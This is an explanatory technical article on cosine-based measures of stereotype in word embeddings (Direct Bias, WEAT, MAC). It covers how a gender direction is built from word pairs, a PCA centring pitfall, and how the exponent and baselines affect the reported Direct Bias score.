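# Direct Bias, WEAT and MAC: cosine-based measures of stereotype in embeddings

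## Word vectors, cosine similarity and what counts as a stereotype in them

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a word so that software can compare words by arithmetic. Sentence embeddings do the same for longer stretches of text. Models learn these vectors from human-written text, so the vectors reflect associations in that text, such as those between jobs and genders or between religions and character traits. Direct Bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and the Mean Average Cosine score (MAC) are three well-known scores meant to measure such associations from the angles between vectors.

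Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced Direct Bias in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They studied a public embedding of three million English words and phrases from Google News articles, in which simple vector arithmetic completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Direct Bias averages how strongly neutral words line up with a gender direction. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the final version of which appeared in *Science* in 2017. They modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT contrasts two lists of words by their closeness to two other lists. Both teams compared two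 groups at a time, but Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) studied race and religion, which involve more than two groups. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, they proposed MAC, an average of cosine distances.

### Learning a vector from a word's company

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) calls this the core insight behind word2vec and GloVe, the methods that produced the embeddings Bolukbasi and Caliskan-Islam tested.

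The skip-gram version of word2vec, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe in detail, shows how company turns into numbers. The program moves through a text one word at a time and uses the current word's vector to predict the words a few places to either side. Every word in the vocabulary has an input vector v and an output vector v′. The predicted probability that word o appears near word w is

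p(o | w) = exp(v′ₒ · v_w) / Σₖ exp(v′ₖ · v_w)

where the dot stands for the inner product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors, step by step, so that the words which really do occur nearby get higher probabilities. Because the full sum is slow to compute, most implementations use a shortcut, such as teaching the program to tell each true neighbour from a handful of randomly drawn words.

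The program learns word vectors from which words appear near each other, without being given definitions. If "nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "patient", "ward" and "hospital", training pulls both input vectors towards the output vectors of those neighbours, so the two input vectors end up pointing in roughly the same direction.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a more exact account. Word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often each pair of words occurs within the same short window. Their vectors roughly encode log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. This quantity is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict and negative for words that do so less often. A vector of 300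 numbers cannot hold a separate entry for every other word, so training keeps the largest patterns in the co-occurrence counts.

This compression makes the relation between two words' vectors depend more on the other words they both appear with than on how often they appear together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months of the year occur together, and the vectors for the months still formed a circle in calendar order, because many other words also vary with the seasons. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar observation about gender, that the parallel between king–queen and man–woman remains after those pairs are removed from the text.

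Word embeddings are useful for measuring stereotypes because raw phrase counts can mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". This happens because writers leave common assumptions unsaid and mark the exceptions. Counting these phrases would make nursing look like a male occupation, yet in the Google News embedding "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male".

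### Cosine similarity

Closeness here means the size of an angle. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. The invented vectors woman = (−3, 4), man = (3, 4) and nurse = (−7, 24) have lengths 5, 5 and 25. The inner product of nurse and woman is (−7)(−3) + (24)(4) = 117, so their cosine is 117 / (25 × 5) = 0.936. For nurse and man, the inner product is −21 + 96 = 75, so the cosine is 0.6. Doubling the nurse vector to (−14, 48) would leave both cosines unchanged, because cosine does not depend on vector length.

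Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and whether a bias measure should do so is open to dispute. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, discuss an argument that length carries information and that the plain inner product is therefore a better measure of bias. They reply that it is unclear how this information affects fairness, and that some applications, such as document clustering, may compare texts by cosine directly. This is a sound defence for those applications, but a weaker one for a system that feeds the raw vectors into a classifier, because their length can affect the output.

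### Group words and neutral words

The definitions of "brother", "queen" and "businesswoman" specify a gender, while those of "nurse", "engineer" and "shoes" do not. Bolukbasi and colleagues base their method on this distinction. "Brother" should be closer to "man" than to "woman", and an embedding that placed it halfway between them would be worse. Closeness to one gender needs explaining only when the word's definition doesn't specify a gender.

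Group words are words that name or mark a social group. For gender they include "he", "she", "man" and "woman". For religion, Manzini and colleagues use words such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and for race Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use first names. Neutral words are the ones whose association with the groups is being tested. Depending on the score, papers call the group words "attributes" or "targets", and the same label can refer to group words in one paper and neutral words in another.

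A neutral word can still be related to gender. Schröder and colleagues give the example of "transsexual", which is tied to the concept of gender as a whole but should not be closer to female terms than to male ones. A word can also count as neutral when the group it describes is not gender-balanced. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that they could recover the actual proportions of women in various occupations from GloVe vectors, so a female association for "nurse" may partly reflect who works as a nurse. Whoever puts "nurse" on the neutral list is deciding how a system should treat the word, and cannot make that decision by inspecting the vectors.

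### Unequal closeness

In the invented example, nurse has a cosine of 0.936 with woman and 0.6 with man. The first figure alone is not strong evidence of a stereotype, because nurses, women and men are all people, and words for people often appear in similar contexts. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that in the real vectors, too, closeness to "woman" is not necessarily a bias, but a difference between the distances to "woman" and "man" suggests one.

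Raw cosine similarity can also mislead in newer language models. Contextual models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a different vector for a word in each sentence, whereas word2vec gives each word a single vector. In many models, all the vectors share a common component, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words have cosines well above zero.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found an extreme case in GPT-2's last layer, where two randomly chosen words have an average cosine of almost 1. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured anisotropy by the share of total variance that falls on a single dimension, and classed nine of nineteen text encoders as anisotropic and the other ten as well spread. On the well-spread encoders, no simple alternative beat cosine by a usable margin at judging how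 similar two sentences are.

A common component can also shrink the difference between two cosines. In the example, adding the vector (0, 15) to woman, man and nurse raises the cosine of nurse with woman to nearly 1.00 and with man to 0.94. The difference between the cosines falls from 0.336 to about 0.055, even though the differences between the word vectors are unchanged. Nurse still has a higher cosine with woman than with man, but the size of the difference is hard to compare between models.

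Even a clear difference between two cosines is weak evidence of a stereotype when it rests on one pair of words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman" suggests a gender stereotype "but is far from conclusive". Most words have several meanings ("man" can be a verb), which makes any single comparison noisy. They therefore represent each group by a small set of words and average over them.

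The definition that Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, set down follows the same idea. For a neutral word w and a set A of group words, let

s(w, A) = the average of cos(w, a) over every word a in A.

The word w is biased if s(w, A) differs from s(w, B), where B is the set for another group. With more than two groups, w is biased if s differs between any two of them.

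In another invented example, "programmer" has cosines of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.24 with "woman", "she" and "female", and of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.30 with "man", "he" and "male". Comparing only "she" and "he" would show no difference, but the averages are 0.25 and 0.32, so the word is closer to the male set by 0.07. Schröder and colleagues require each group word to have a counterpart in the other set that differs from it only in the group. Pairing "queen" with "man" would break this condition, and the result would mix gender with royalty.

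Taken literally, this definition counts nearly every word as stereotyped, because two averages of measured cosines are almost never exactly equal. It defines zero bias but doesn't specify how much a given difference matters or how to combine the differences for many words into one number.

### One word and a list of words

Researchers usually want to know whether a list of occupations or a whole embedding is biased, rather than just a single word such as "nurse". Averaging over the words can mislead, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Schröder and colleagues count a list as biased if even one word on it is biased because, they argue, the individual associations can still do harm.

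A list of words can be biased in two ways. The first is stereotype in the narrow sense, where different neutral words lean towards different groups. If engineer has the vector (7, 24), the mirror image of nurse, then nurse leans towards woman by 0.336 and engineer leans towards man by the same amount. The average lean of the list {nurse, engineer} is zero, although each word clearly leans to one side. The second is skew, where the words lean towards one group on average. If we replace engineer with librarian, whose vector (−9, 40) leans towards woman by about 0.263, the list {nurse, librarian} has an average lean of 0.30 towards woman, and neither word leans towards man. Most real lists show some of both, for instance when a few occupations lean strongly towards women and a larger number lean mildly towards men.

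De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues distinguished stereotype from skew in *Stereotype and Skew* (2021), a study of how language models predict pronouns. They gave models sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", with the pronoun hidden, and recorded whether each model preferred "he" or "she". They measured stereotype by how much better a model did on sentences that match the usual gender of an occupation than on sentences that reverse it. They measured skew by the difference between its results for male and for female pronouns. They point out that a model that always chose "he" would not sort occupations by gender but would still represent workers as male. Across the ready-made models they tested, those with more skew tended to show less stereotype. One of their corrections removed skew but increased stereotype, a trade-off that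 a single score for "gender bias" would have hidden.

Schröder and colleagues' 2021 preprint applies these ideas to vectors. It keeps skew as a difference in average closeness but defines stereotype more loosely than the narrow sense does. Under its formula, a list contains a stereotype if any two of its words lean by different amounts. Nurse at 0.336 and librarian at 0.263 would qualify, even though both lean towards woman. The looser definition registers degrees and needs no sharp boundary between "female" and "male" occupations, but it makes it harder to tell whether the words on a list lean in opposite directions. That distinction matters most when someone reads a score, because opposite leanings can average to zero while every word on the list is biased.

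## How the bias direction is built from word pairs

Direct Bias compares every neutral word with one reference direction, so its value depends on how a researcher finds that direction. A single pair such as "woman" and "man" would supply one, but single pairs are noisy, so Bolukbasi and colleagues pool several. Their paper describes the pooling in two similar-sounding ways, one of which can remove the bias direction when run with standard software.

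### From defining sets to a direction

The construction starts from defining sets, which are small sets of words that differ mainly in the group they refer to. For gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues use pairs such as {she, he} and {daughter, son}, but their method allows sets of any size so that it can also handle race or religion. They first scale every word vector to length 1.

The next step is to average the vectors in each set and subtract that average from each member, which removes what the words have in common. "Daughter" and "son" both concern children and families, and subtracting their average leaves only the difference between them. The subtraction also removes any lean toward one gender that the words share. In the Google News embedding, for example, "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further out. Without this step, the largest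 variation among "he", "she", "brother" and "sister" might well be between pronouns and nouns rather than between genders.

We then pool what is left. If D₁, …, Dₙ are the defining sets and μᵢ is the average vector of set Dᵢ, the pooled matrix is

C = Σᵢ (1/|Dᵢ|) Σ_{w in Dᵢ} (w − μᵢ)(w − μᵢ)ᵀ

where |Dᵢ| is the number of words in the set and the vectors are columns. For any direction b of length 1, the number bᵀCb measures how far the centred words spread along b: it takes the average squared projection in each set and adds these up. The first principal component is the direction with the largest spread. The second has the largest spread among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k components span the bias subspace. With k = 1 the subspace is a single bias direction, g.

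For one pair, the procedure reduces to subtraction. The midpoint of "she" and "he" is (she + he)/2, so the centred vectors are (she − he)/2 and −(she − he)/2. These vary only along she − he, which is therefore the bias direction.

The invented vectors from the previous section, woman = (−3, 4) and man = (3, 4), become (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Subtracting their midpoint, (0, 0.8), leaves (−0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0), so the bias direction pointing towards "woman" is g = (−1, 0). The cosine of nurse = (−7, 24) with g is 7/25 = 0.28. Multiplying this by 1.2, the distance between the two scaled group words, gives 0.336, which is the difference between nurse's cosines with "woman" and "man". For any single pair, a word's cosine with the bias direction is proportional to the difference between its cosines with the two words in the pair.

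For several pairs with difference vectors d₁, …, dₙ, the same algebra gives

C = ¼ Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

Swapping the words in a pair doesn't change C, because the two minus signs cancel. A pair whose words are twice as far apart has four times the weight in C, so a few widely separated pairs can shift the bias direction towards their own differences.

### Evidence for one gender direction

The difference vector between "grandmother" and "grandfather" differs from the one between "gal" and "guy". The two would be identical if gender were all that separated the words in each pair, but Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why it isn't. Different pairs carry different biases. For example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and this gap is larger than for other gender pairs. Some words have extra meanings, as "grandfather" does when a law grandfathers in an old arrangement.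 Word counts in any finite text also contain random noise.

They therefore checked ten pairs against human judgement. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, listed words they considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words they associated with gender stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often for each list. They then used each pair to classify the words, so that a word counted as female if, for example, its vector was closer to "she" than to "he". Random guessing would get half the words right.

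| Pair | Correct on definitional words | Correct on stereotypical words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Every pair tracks gender well above chance, but two rather different directions can both sort most of a list correctly. To test whether the pairs share a common direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the principal components of the ten differences, each scaled to length 1. The first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. For comparison, they drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. The share of variance explained then fell gradually from one component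 to the next. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so no single direction can account for much more than a tenth of the total.

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) found that the difference vectors of the same ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, compared with 0.00 for differences between randomly chosen words. For ten unit vectors with an average cosine of 0.5, the first component must explain at least (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 55% of their total squared length, which agrees with Bolukbasi's finding.

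Random unit vectors are a weak baseline because real word vectors have structure of their own. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) therefore also tests pairs of random words and pairs that match one gendered word with one random word. The half-gendered pairs also showed a marked drop after the first component, but it was smaller than the drop for true male–female pairs. So some of the first component's dominance comes just from having gendered words in the list, and the rest comes from pairing them.

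One dominant direction can still leave much of the variation unexplained. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) used a longer list of pairs and found that the first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten more than 93%. The rest is partly noise and partly associations peculiar to one pair, as with "babysit", but the percentages don't show how much is due to each.

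A linear subspace might also be the wrong way to represent gender bias. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this by building a version of the method that can capture non-linear structure. They tried five non-linear variants and mixtures of them, removed the bias each one found, and compared the results with those of the ordinary linear method. The non-linear versions did about as well as the linear one, but no better, on WEAT, a test with occupation words, and a test of associations among neutral words. These results support using a linear subspace for gender, but they don't show that one dimension is enough.

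### The centring trap

Bolukbasi and colleagues write, when introducing the gender direction, that they computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors. When they set out their algorithm later, they subtract each defining set's own mean, as described above. The two descriptions agree only if the average of the difference vectors is not subtracted. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts that average as its first step, because it measures variation around the mean.

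For gender differences, the mean is what we want to keep. If d̄ is the average of the difference vectors, then

(1/n) Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)(dᵢ − d̄)ᵀ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ − d̄d̄ᵀ

and the last term takes out the shared gender direction. What remains is the disagreement between pairs.

Suppose woman − man = (−6, 0), she − he = (−6, 1) and sister − brother = (−6, −1). All three differences point almost straight left. Their squared horizontal parts add up to 108 and their squared vertical parts to 2, so pair-by-pair centring gives a horizontal direction that explains 98% of the variance. Ordinary PCA on the differences first subtracts their mean, (−6, 0), which leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its first component is therefore vertical, perpendicular to the direction the pairs share. This problem gets worse as the pairs agree more closely, and if all three differences were identical, subtracting the mean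 would leave only zeros.

Centring each word pair on its own mean leaves one half-difference and its exact opposite, so the vectors already average to zero. Software that always subtracts a mean therefore doesn't change them. Vargas and Cotterell prove this for defining sets of two words, and show that Bolukbasi's algorithm amounts to PCA on the pair-centred vectors.

A comment in the source code of Responsibly, a Python library for measuring and reducing bias in word embeddings, describes this discrepancy. It begins, "There is a mistake in the article", quotes the sentence about the ten difference vectors and then, after the words "however in the source code", links to a passage of Bolukbasi's own program. The developer was objecting to the article's wording, not the bias direction itself, and followed the original code. The function directly below the comment scales the vectors of both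 words in a pair to length 1, finds their midpoint, subtracts it from each and passes both results to PCA.

In a second, more tentative comment, the developer writes of the formula in the algorithm section, "It seems there is a mistake there", but adds that the step is probably the same as PCA with a different matrix routine, the singular value decomposition (SVD). Vargas and Cotterell's proof confirms this guess, so the formula contains no substantive error. Because C is symmetric, its SVD gives the same directions as PCA on the pair-centred words.

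Bolukbasi's published results also suggest the safe version, in which the mean is not subtracted from the differences, because the first component is much larger than the others. If ten unit differences all had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, subtracting their mean would leave nine components with about 11% of the variance each. Real pairs are less regular, but a dominant first component is much easier to explain if the mean was kept.

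Later papers treat centring in different ways. Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *VERB*, a tool for visualising bias in embeddings, include a "subtle note" that difference vectors do not need centring. This is right but too mild, because centring them does harm. *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022) treats PCA on stacked differences and PCA on pair-centred words as separate methods, but they differ only if the first subtracts the mean. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* contrasts its uncentred calculation with the centred PCA of hard debiasing, Bolukbasi's method for removing bias, and warns that centring can produce a subspace that misses the origin. When each pair is centred separately, the mean is zero, so the two calculations do not differ in this way.

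The confusion persists in recent papers. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) describes the midpoint subtraction for each pair. A year later, Kresin and colleagues write that they assume the differences have a mean of zero. If that were true, the pairs would have no gender direction in common. But their formula multiplies the raw differences together, which keeps the shared direction. Anyone comparing Direct Bias values from different papers should check which matrix went into the PCA, because "first principal component of the gender pairs" could describe either matrix.

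### A counterexample with two pairs

Even with correct centring, the first component need not be the average difference between the groups. In their 2024 paper, Schröder and colleagues construct a case in which the two are at right angles. It has two groups, A and C, with two words each, and a number r greater than 1 that stretches the vectors vertically. With r = 2, the pairs are

a₁ = (−1, 2) and c₁ = (1, −2)

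a₂ = (−1, −2) and c₂ = (1, 2)

Each pair has its midpoint at the origin, so subtracting the means changes nothing. Across the four words, the squared horizontal coordinates sum to 4 and the squared vertical coordinates sum to 16. The first component is therefore vertical, b = (0, 1), and explains 80% of the variance. But the differences a₁ − c₁ = (−2, 4) and a₂ − c₂ = (−2, −4) average to (−2, 0), which is horizontal.

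A neutral word t = (0, 1) has cosines of 0.894 and −0.894 with a₁ and a₂, which average to zero, and its cosines with c₁ and c₂ also average to zero. Schröder's definition compares average closeness to each group, so t is unbiased under it. But the absolute cosine of t with b is 1, the highest possible Direct Bias score. The word u = (1, 0) has a cosine of −0.447 with both words of group A and 0.447 with both words of group C, which makes it as biased as a word can be under Schröder's definition. Yet its Direct Bias score is 0, because u is at right angles to b.

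This proves the formal claim that neither a Direct Bias of zero nor equal average closeness guarantees the other. It is less clear how much this counts against the method in practice. Schröder and colleagues describe t as equidistant to each word pair, but in the first pair their t has a cosine of 0.894 with a₁ and −0.894 with c₁, so it is much closer to group A. In the second pair it is closer to group C by the same amount. It is neutral only when the two pairs are averaged, so a high score for t is not obviously wrong. The zero for u is harder to defend, because u is closer to group C in both pairs.

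The two pairs also violate the method's assumption that the words in each defining set differ mainly in the group they mark. If they did, the two differences would point roughly the same way, but here the cosine between them is −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. For a general r the cosine is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), which is negative exactly when r is greater than 1. So in this family of examples, PCA returns a direction other than the average difference only when the cosine is negative. Bolukbasi's ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5, well above zero. Computing the cosine between the two differences before running PCA would have revealed the problem.

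Other ways of finding a direction avoid this failure. Rathore and colleagues describe one that subtracts the average of one group's words from the average of the other's. It needs neither matched pairs nor lists of equal length, and it returns the horizontal direction in the counterexample. SAME, a score that Schröder and colleagues proposed in their 2021 preprint, also uses a mean difference. A direction built this way follows the definition of average closeness by design, but t would then score 0 even though it leans strongly within each pair.

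### Outlier pairs in BERT

In real models, word pairs sometimes differ in direction. Schröder and colleagues computed BERT vectors for 25 gender pairs and compared each pair's direction with the others and with the first principal component. The pairs' directions correlated only weakly. The first component mostly reflected two pairs whose directions differed sharply from the rest. When the researchers left those two out, it represented the other 23 better.

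With the full list, a score reported as gender bias in BERT would mainly have measured alignment with whatever distinguishes two unusual pairs. One possible explanation is that the words in those pairs lie unusually far apart, which would give the pairs extra weight in C because lengths are squared. Another is the centring trap, because PCA around the mean difference picks out the pairs that deviate most from the others. Schröder and colleagues used scikit-learn's PCA routine, which subtracts the mean of its input. They describe Direct Bias as the first component over the pairs' individual directions, and the bias subspace as the result of centring within each set, so their experiment could have used either procedure.

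Schröder and colleagues advise computing the cosines between the pairs' directions, and between each pair and the first component, before trusting that component. If one or two pairs are outliers, different pairs may be needed. Weak correlations throughout suggest that a single direction cannot represent the groups, in which case they point out that one could use a subspace with several components.

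### How much the choice of pair matters

Researchers sometimes use one pair instead of pooling several. Zhang and colleagues find Bolukbasi's paper ambiguous on this point, since it uses she–he alone to explore occupational stereotypes and ten pairs for debiasing. The code that Bolukbasi and colleagues published on GitHub is clearer because it includes a file they describe as the ten pairs "we use to define the gender direction".

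Zhang's team scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of the ten pairs separately, using the difference between a profession's cosines with the two words. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned towards the same gender under all ten pairs. Agreement on the direction of bias had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The size of the bias also varied with the choice of pair. To decide what counts as a large change, Zhang and colleagues scored about 48,000 common words with every pair and found a standard deviation of 0.053. On average, 69% of switches between pairs changed a profession's score by more than that. Under RIPA, a closely related score that leaves word vectors at their original lengths, "surgeon" leaned male with she–he and female with woman–man.

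Capital letters made a difference too. Replacing a pair with its capitalised form, such as She–He for she–he, gave an average kappa of 0.42. For she–he itself agreement was 0.65, but for gal–guy it was 0.03, so the capitalised pair told the researchers almost nothing about the results of the original. (Gal and Guy are also first names, which may be part of the reason.)

Some pairs classified words by gender better than others, but the ranking depended on the test. Zhang and colleagues collected 26 animal names that specify a sex, such as "hen" and "rooster". Going by their agreement figures, she–he classified 20 of them correctly and female–male 14, barely better than guessing. Mother–father did best on 58 words for traits that a well-known psychological questionnaire treats as masculine or feminine, with a kappa of 0.45, although it had been one of the weaker pairs on animals. Woman–man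 was among the best on animals but scored only 0.07 on traits.

Much of this instability follows from the geometry. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two axes 60 degrees apart would give the same sign to two thirds of the words, a kappa of about 0.33. Agreement on the professions was somewhat higher. Zhang and colleagues also found that pairs closer to parallel agreed more often on which way a profession leaned.

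Zhang's results are strong evidence against relying on one pair, but they do not test the pooled direction. A simple calculation suggests how much pooling could help. Suppose all differences have length 1 and any two of them have cosine ρ. Then the directions obtained from two separate lists of n pairs have the cosine

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and ten pairs in each list, the cosine between the two directions is 0.91, compared with 0.5 for two single pairs. Actual pairs vary more than this calculation assumes, so 0.91 is probably optimistic for the Google News embedding. With ρ = 0.1, which is closer to the weak correlations in BERT, the cosine for two lists of ten pairs would be only 0.53, and the choice of list could still determine which way many words lean.

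## How Direct Bias averages over neutral words

Once researchers have a bias direction g, they need only a list of neutral words to compute Direct Bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues define it as

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ_{w in N} |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

where N is the list, |N| is the number of words on it and c is an exponent that the researcher chooses. The per-word score is the cosine between the word and g. Its sign shows which group the word leans towards, and its size shows how closely the word lines up with g. The formula drops the sign, raises the size to the power c and averages the results.

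### Signs and extremes

With g pointing towards "woman", the invented vectors for nurse, engineer and librarian have cosines of 0.28, −0.28 and 0.22 with g. The cosines for nurse and engineer average to zero, but the list {nurse, engineer} has a Direct Bias of 0.28 with c = 1 because the measure averages absolute values. Opposite leanings therefore don't cancel, and a list that contains a stereotype in the narrow sense cannot score zero. The absolute value also means that the arbitrary sign of a principal component doesn't matter, since replacing g with −g leaves the score unchanged.

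Direct Bias cannot distinguish stereotype, where some jobs lean towards women and others towards men, from skew, where all of them lean towards the same gender. The list {nurse, engineer} has one job leaning each way and scores 0.28. The list {nurse, librarian} scores nearly the same, 0.25, although both jobs lean towards women.

Also reporting the signed average recovers some of this information. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, trained a separate 50-dimensional word2vec embedding on the output of each of twelve language models, and another on human-written texts. They scored 50 neutral words, such as "nurse" and "manager", with c = 1. Direct Bias for gender was similar across the embeddings, but the signed average leaned male for the human texts and female for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts.

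Gemma-7B and Gemini-pro had the signed averages closest to zero, but they had about as much Direct Bias for gender as the other models. Their averages are probably near zero because opposite leanings cancel, so it is doubtful that these are the most balanced models, as Smith and colleagues concluded from the averages.

Averaging also hides how the bias is spread over the list. If one word in a hundred has a cosine of 0.5 with g and the rest have zero, Direct Bias is 0.005. A list of a hundred words that all have a cosine of 0.01 scores twice as high, though none of them is noticeably biased. Adding words with cosines near zero lowers a list's score without changing the vector of any biased word. Every word counts equally, however rare it is, although Bolukbasi and colleagues note that weighting words by frequency would be a natural extension.

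### The exponent c

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe c as setting how strict the measurement is. Four invented cosines show its effect:

| Word | cos(w, g) | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hairdresser | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| carpenter | −0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| baker | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| cashier | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| Direct Bias | | 0.75 | 0.155 | 0.050 |

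With c = 0, a word counts as 0 if it is exactly at right angles to g and as 1 otherwise. Many programming languages evaluate zero to the power zero as 1, so an implementation without a special case for this would count "cashier" as 1 too. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest setting c to 0 for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable.

Real cosines are almost never exactly zero, and a cosine of 0.00000001, which could be a rounding error, counts as much as one of 0.40. Almost any list of real words therefore scores 1 in almost any embedding, so the score can't be used to rank embeddings or detect improvement. Counting the words whose cosine exceeds some tolerance would be more useful. With a tolerance of 0.1, half of the words in the table would count as biased.

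With c = 1, each word contributes in proportion to the size of its cosine, while c = 2 gives more weight to words with large cosines. The hairdresser supplies 65% of the total at c = 1 and 80% at c = 2. Four words that each had a cosine of 0.155 would match the table's score at c = 1, but at c = 2 they would score only 0.024, about half the table's 0.05. The gap is the variance of the cosines' sizes, because the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The squared cosine is the share of a word's squared length that lies along g, which averages 5% in the table.

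The absolute value of a cosine is at most 1, so raising c can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Scores computed with different values of c are therefore not comparable. Schröder and colleagues prove that Direct Bias stays between 0 and 1 for any c of at least zero, whichever group words define g, and they take this to make scores comparable between models. But a shared range is a weak form of comparability, because two scales with the same range can still assign different values to the same amount of bias.

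### The original result of 0.08

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 327 occupation words as the neutral list, set c to 1 and obtained a Direct Bias of 0.08 for the 300-dimensional Google News vectors. They write that this "confirms that many occupation words have substantial component along the gender direction". Responsibly's documentation gives 0.073 for the same vectors. A slightly different word list would be enough to explain the gap, and Zhang and colleagues count only 320 professions in the list they took from Bolukbasi.

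A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, so a typical occupation word is nearly at right angles to the gender direction g, with only 0.64% of its squared length along g. Random directions in 300 dimensions are also nearly at right angles to each other, so to judge whether 0.08 is small, we need to know what cosine to expect by chance.

Suppose a neutral word's vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction. No direction is special, so we can rotate the axes until g is the first one, and the cosine of u with g is then the first coordinate of u. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shows with the same argument. For d = 300, this is 0.058.

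That figure is a root mean square, whereas Direct Bias with c = 1 averages absolute values. To convert it we need the shape of the distribution. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the density of the cosine z as proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), which is close to a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√d when d is large. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. So the expected Direct Bias of random directions is

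√(2/π) × 1/√d = √(2/(πd))

which for d = 300 is √(2/(300π)) ≈ 0.046, or an angle of about 87 degrees. The published 0.08 is about 1.7 times this reference value. Luck cannot explain the difference: for 327 independent random directions, the average would vary by only about 0.002 from one draw to another.

The baseline of 0.046 is probably too low for real embeddings, because their directions are not random. Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 pairs of words from the Google News embedding and found an average cosine of 0.13, whereas random directions would average zero. The cosines between their random difference vectors had a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.058 for random directions. Random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.09 in about 120 dimensions.

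The embedding's vocabulary makes a better baseline. Zhang's standard deviation of 0.053 for common words, around a mean of almost zero, is for differences between two cosines, so we have to divide it by the distance between the two group words. That distance is 0.88 for "she" and "he", whose cosine is 0.61, and 0.68 for "woman" and "man", whose cosine is 0.77. This gives an average absolute cosine for common words of between about 0.05 and 0.06. The estimate is rough because the standard deviation pools ten pairs, while the directions come from single pairs. It suggests that occupations align with gender more than ordinary words do, but by less than the comparison with 0.046 implies.

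Because Direct Bias is an average, it cannot show whether "many" occupations have a "substantial" component. If 40 of the 327 words had a cosine of 0.30 and the other 287 had 0.05, Direct Bias would be 0.08. It would also be 0.08 if every word had a cosine of 0.08, although no job would then be strongly gendered.

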